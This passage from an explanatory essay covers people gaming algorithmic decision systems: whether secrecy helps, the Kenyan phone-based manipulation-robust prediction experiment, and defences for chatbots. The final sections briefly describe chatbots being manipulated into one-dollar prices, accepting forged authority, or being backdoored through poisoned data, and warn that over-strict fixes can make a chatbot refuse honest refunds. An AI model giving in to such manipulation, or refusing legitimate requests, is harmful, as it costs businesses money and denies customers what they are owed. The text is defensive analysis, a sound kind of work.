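An appeal has to be usable, though, to be a fair alternative to gaming. A school meets that standard if it offers to re-mark any answer within a week. A welfare claimant who must wait a year for a hearing, without knowing what in her application counted against her, has a stronger case for working out what the model responds to and presenting her true circumstances in that form. She still wouldn't be entitled to invent a disability, because the money would come from a budget that other claimants depend on.

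## What reduces gaming, and does secrecy help?

Deployers that worry about gaming usually keep their rules secret and retrain their models from time to time, so that the tricks people discover stop working. Some evidence suggests that secrecy helps. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case in Colombia, where local officials learned the rule for deciding who qualified for a government programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

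But people can game a rule that nobody has shown them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the same paper, repeats a Bloomberg story about a lender that judged applicants by how they used their phones. A fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study which applications it approved. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much more people would learn from disclosure than they can find out on their own.

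### What a gamer needs to know

Cofone and Strandburg think that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. On their account, telling people about a system leads to harmful gaming only if several conditions hold together:

- The system relies on proxies that follow the real criterion only loosely.
- People can change the features it uses, and a better decision is worth more to them than the change costs.
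- They understand how the system combines its features well enough to change the right ones together.
- The disclosure tells them something they would not have guessed.
- The change leaves them no more deserving of a good result than before.

One of their examples is an employer whose software prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't game the software, because she can't change her height. But she can challenge the employer, for instance by pointing out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily.

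In another example, the police look for drug couriers among passengers who pay cash for a ticket at the last minute. A courier who knows this could pay by card two weeks ahead, but cards leave more records than cash, and couriers may not know their travel plans that early. If the change would make smuggling much harder, they may keep buying tickets the same way.

The table applies the conditions to a credit score and to an insurer's fraud model that flags claims made within thirty days of buying a policy.

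| Condition | The insurer's fraud model | A credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proxy loose? | Yes. Honest people sometimes claim early, and fraudsters can claim late. | Partly. Past payments say a lot about future ones, but the number of cards says less. |
| Can people change it cheaply? | Yes, by waiting | They can open a card in minutes, but a record of paying on time takes years. |
| Can they work out what to change? | Easily, if the date alone triggers the flag; less easily if the model combines it with many other features | Roughly. They may know the main factors but not the exact effect of each. |
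| Does disclosure add much? | Yes. Few people would guess the number thirty. | Not about late payments, which anyone would expect to count; more about the exact weights |
| Are they still undeserving afterwards? | Yes. A false claim is just as false on day thirty-one. | Not always. Someone who starts paying on time may become a safer borrower. |

The insurer has a good case for hiding the number thirty, but a much weaker one for hiding that it looks at dates. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this kind of partial disclosure. They report that banks and credit bureaus already name the features they use without giving the exact weights, and that Canadian banks publish their criteria for assessing mortgage risk, including income, employment and savings, which applicants can't easily fake. A deployer can also nearly always reveal what its model predicts, because knowing that a parole model predicts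 rearrest doesn't tell a prisoner how to lower the predicted risk.

Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect many trained models, because an applicant may have to change many features in a coordinated way. That argument is weaker when people can try repeatedly. Dana Simmons did not understand Edgenuity's marker when she started, and the program that beat KataGo found its trick by playing, without an explanation of how KataGo chose its moves. A borrower who applies for one loan a year can't experiment like that. Limiting attempts may therefore protect a system better than hiding its formula, although an honest applicant who mistyped her income would also have to wait before trying again.

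Deployers have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that it can hide bias or careless design, and that a deployer could often invest in a proxy that is harder to game instead. Secrecy is easier than building a better test, so a regulator should ask for evidence before it accepts the risk of gaming as an excuse for secrecy.

### Telling auditors instead of the public

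Eli Talbert, a data scientist for US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, is more worried about disclosure. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), Talbert argues that once people can see the criteria, they work to satisfy them rather than the purpose behind them, and that they can adapt faster than an institution can revise its system. The article's example is credit scoring, where an industry grew up to raise people's scores without making them more creditworthy.

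Talbert would restrict public disclosure when people have strong incentives to game the system, they have the technical capacity to infer how inputs affect decisions, and there is a gap between what the system measures and what it is for. Regulators, auditors and qualified researchers would then see the details under controlled access. The model is the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where researchers use sensitive records in a secure setting and the records stay private. Deployers would also have to tell regulators about statistically significant differences in how a system treats different groups. People would still learn that a system had assessed them and what general kinds of information it used, and they could challenge the result.

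Talbert agrees with Cofone and Strandburg that gaming needs a gap between proxy and purpose, but they read credit scoring differently. For Cofone and Strandburg, someone who learns the factors and starts paying her debts on time has learned good financial behaviour. Talbert is concerned with people who raise their scores but remain just as risky. Both kinds of borrower exist, and neither account includes figures on how many there are of each.

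The condition about technical capacity is also a problem for Talbert's proposal. If people can already infer the rule, hiding it achieves less. Secrecy is most useful against people who want to game a system but can't work out how, such as an applicant who gets one answer a year without reasons. These people also most need an explanation if the answer is wrong.

Talbert accepts that less disclosure makes decisions harder to challenge. He or she answers the objection that regulators may fail to act by arguing that governments should strengthen them, for instance with independent auditors with the power to inspect private models. This is a reasonable long-term plan, but a claimant whose benefits fall this year can't wait for it. Individual challenges can also expose faults, as they did in Idaho's Medicaid dispute.

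### Companies that sell the explanation

Some companies that say transparency would let users game their systems also sell users help with gaming them. Sax and Wang call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". Besides the paid reports on the FICO score, they discuss Tinder Concierge, a coaching service that the dating company announced and later dropped. Its staff would have helped paying users choose photos and behave in ways that might bring better matches.

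Sax and Wang raise three objections. First, a company that sells help with a confusing system has a reason to keep the system confusing. Second, people who can pay get an advantage over people who can't, which matters more when someone is applying for a mortgage than when they are looking for a date. Third, once companies sell transparency, people may stop thinking they are owed it, and companies can present it in whatever way sells best.

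These objections are mostly predictions. One of the two services never opened, and Sax and Wang's account of the other doesn't establish that selling reports made the score more obscure. But the FICO reports weaken the usual defence of secrecy, because a company can't credibly claim that an explanation would ruin its score while selling that explanation to anyone. If the company replied that it sells only selected advice, it could safely publish that advice for free and lose only the revenue.

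### Rules that allow for faking

A deployer can also try to design a rule that still works after people know it. Raising the threshold to offset faking puts honest people at a disadvantage, and deployers often don't know enough to use only features that cause the desired outcome. Policymakers often leave out any feature that people can manipulate, according to *Strategic Feature Selection*. This discards information, since the number of calls someone makes may help predict her income even if she could make a few extra ones.

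Retraining has a different weakness, which Björkegren and colleagues illustrate with a simulation. They fitted an ordinary rule to three honest behaviours, and its average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people responded to it. They then retrained the rule on the new behaviour and let people respond again, repeating this 1,000 times. The rule kept alternating between relying heavily on the behaviour that was easiest to fake and almost ignoring it, and each version looked accurate until people adapted. A rule that accounted for faking from the start had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

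The researchers chose numbers that make gaming very damaging. In simulations based on real phone users, about four rounds of retraining came close to matching the rule that accounted for faking, but further rounds made the results worse.

### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including their calls, texts and battery charging. It imitated the apps of lenders that turn phone use into a credit score. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid rewards instead.

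In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which gave the researchers a record of normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each person money to change one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The amounts also varied at random, and some offers deducted money. The researchers could then measure how much each behaviour changed for a given reward.

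They assumed that faking gets harder the more someone does of it. If a person changes a behaviour by d units, the cost to her is ½ × c × d², where c measures how hard that behaviour is to fake. If each unit earns r shillings, she gains most by choosing

d = r ÷ c

A reward of 1 shilling that produces 2 extra calls therefore means that c is 0.5. The measured value of c was 0.48 for making a call and about 0.035 for sending a text, so the same reward would produce about 29 extra texts a week. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) lists dozens of other behaviours. The value for receiving a call was higher, at 1.11, because someone else has to ring. For the average length of a person's calls, in seconds, it was more than three million, which means that the reward hardly changed call length.

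Some people also found faking easier than others. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average than the rest. With unexplained differences between people included, someone near the top of the range found it twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

### How the adjusted rule works

An ordinary rule for a single behaviour sets a payment of α + βx, where x is what the app observes, α is a fixed amount and β is the weight on the behaviour. The deployer chooses α and β so that payments to honest people come as close as possible to the right amount, y. In other words, it makes the average of this as small as possible:

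(y − α − βx)²

The adjusted rule uses the behaviour that the rule itself will provoke. A weight of β leads people to add β ÷ c, so the deployer minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β ÷ c))²

People fake by different amounts, so the deployer can't fully correct for faking by subtracting the same amount from everyone. Suppose a rule pays 1 shilling per text, and one person sends 10 extra texts while another sends 40. If the deployer subtracts the average, 25, from both, it still misjudges each of them by 15 shillings. If the rule pays half a shilling per text, they send 5 and 20 extra texts. After subtracting the new average, the deployer misjudges each by 7.5 texts, or 3.75 shillings. Halving the weight on each text cuts the error to a quarter, but it also halves the rule's response to honest differences in texting, so the best weight is a compromise.

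The researchers applied this to several behaviours at once, with a limit of three per rule so that participants could follow it. These are the weights for predicting income, in shillings:

| Behaviour during the week | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | Not used |
| Each text sent or received between 6 and 10 p.m. | Not used | −0.121 |
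| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The adjusted rule relies much less on the number of texts sent, which is very easy to change, and only slightly less on calls.

### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were high earners. Other offers depended on guesses about intelligence, marital status or technical skill. The researchers randomly assigned the ordinary or the adjusted rule. They told some participants only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how each behaviour would change their payment.

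Among participants who had to guess the rule, only 38.5% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall pattern supports the view that disclosing the formula helps people game a system they can't easily explore.

The researchers then compared each payment with the amount the person should have received. The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the offers.

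| Situation | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, with the rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, with the rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. If a deployer switched from the ordinary rule to the adjusted one when it disclosed its rule, error would increase by only 9.3%, less than half as much. Secrecy still had some value, because the adjusted rule was about 11% less accurate after disclosure than before.

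When nobody had a reason to fake, the adjusted rule's error was about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's, because the adjusted rule relies less on informative behaviours that are easy to change.

The result is encouraging but may not carry over to a bank. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could have been due to chance, and only the combined results were statistically clear. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so both rules were poor predictors. The researchers also invited people to act like high earners. Real borrowers might fake less because they fear the consequences, or more because a loan is worth more than a week's reward.

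A lender would also have to pay for experiments like these and might have to repeat them, for instance if the price of calls changed. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The predictions matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In simulations, a rule based on these predictions still predicted income much better than the ordinary rule did, and intelligence about equally well.

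### Limiting what a chatbot can give away

The Kenyan method needs a list of behaviours that a deployer can measure and price. A chatbot's users can type anything, so nobody can draw up that list in advance. Deployers of systems that talk or act can instead limit what a user gains from a successful trick.

The simplest way to reduce gaming is to let ordinary software control prices and refunds. A customer could still persuade a car dealer's chatbot to agree that a Tahoe costs one dollar, but the sales system would look up the real price and reject the order. Anthropic took a partial step in this direction in 2025 by making its shopkeeping model check costs before quoting a price, but it made so many other changes at the same time that it is unclear how much this one helped.

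Permissions also need to be handled outside the conversation. Forged board papers worked on the shop's model because it could accept a change of authority in a conversation. The forgery would have failed if managers could change permissions only through a separate account with its own password.

Such limits make the system somewhat less flexible for honest customers. Someone whose goods arrive broken may deserve a refund that the software has no rule for, and a model that can't grant one will have to send her to staff.

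### Asking a person first

A deployer can require a member of staff to approve any costly action the model proposes. The approver should not have the same weaknesses as the model, which was a problem with the AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop. A person is less likely to fall for the same tricks, but one who sees hundreds of requests a day may start approving requests without reading them.

A threshold for approval also gives people something new to game. If a shop automatically approves refunds of up to $20, a customer who makes fifty claims of $19 receives $950 before anyone reviews them. The shop therefore needs a limit on each customer's total as well as on each claim. Honest customers with large claims will have to wait for review, so it makes sense to base the limits on what the business can afford to lose rather than have a person review every refund.

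Human checks can also protect people from false accusations, which is why ICML's organisers used them on the reviews they had flagged in 2026.

### Delaying what a model learns from users

If a model learns from live conversations, every user has some influence over what it tells other people. The deployer can reduce this influence by keeping the model fixed, collecting conversations separately, and checking them before training a new version. It can then compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions before releasing the new one.

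Limiting each user to a small percentage of the training data may not be enough. If a company trained on a million conversations and let each user supply up to 0.1% of them, one person could contribute 1,000, four times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in 2025. Chat logs may not have the same effect as those documents, but limiting the number of examples per user would be safer than limiting the percentage.

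The delay also holds back useful corrections. If a chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect, people who speak that dialect will have to put up with the mistakes until the next version. And a fixed model can still have weaknesses, such as repeating whatever users dictate, as Tay did.

### Testing with people who want to win

Before launch, a deployer can pay people to get as much as they can out of the system, but these testers need many attempts to find tricks that rarely work. Strange bargaining stories, for example, worked against GPT-5 only once in 200 attempts. At that rate, a tester who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of seeing the trick work at least once. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 600 attempts, and customers may make that many in a day.

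Test attempts also have to resemble real use. One journalist wore down Anthropic's shopkeeping model over a very long conversation, so a test of short conversations would have missed the problem. Repairs also need new testers, because a defence may stop only the tricks its designers have seen, as happened with the improved Go programs.

Testing delays a launch, but a bad fix can do more lasting harm to honest users. If developers respond to every successful trick by making a chatbot stricter, it may start refusing ordinary requests for refunds. They should therefore test the chatbot on honest requests as well as hostile ones, and check that it still grants the honest ones.

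### Watching for repeated patterns

Some tricks appear only after launch, and people who find a good one tend to repeat or share it. Looking at many cases together can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single case, as it did with the paid articles that Tang and colleagues traced in China in 2026. A shop could similarly look for refund requests from many customers that are worded almost identically. It would have to keep records of conversations, which would give honest customers somewhat less privacy.

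A detector will also flag some honest customers. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 customers are gaming its chatbot, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the honest customers. Of the 288 people flagged, 198 have done nothing wrong, which is more than two-thirds. It would be reasonable to ask all 288 for a receipt, but not to close their accounts.

Even a real pattern may not be evidence of cheating. Customers may copy a sentence from one another because it is the only wording that gets the chatbot to grant a refund the shop owes them. Before blocking the sentence, the shop should check whether the people who used it were entitled to a refund.
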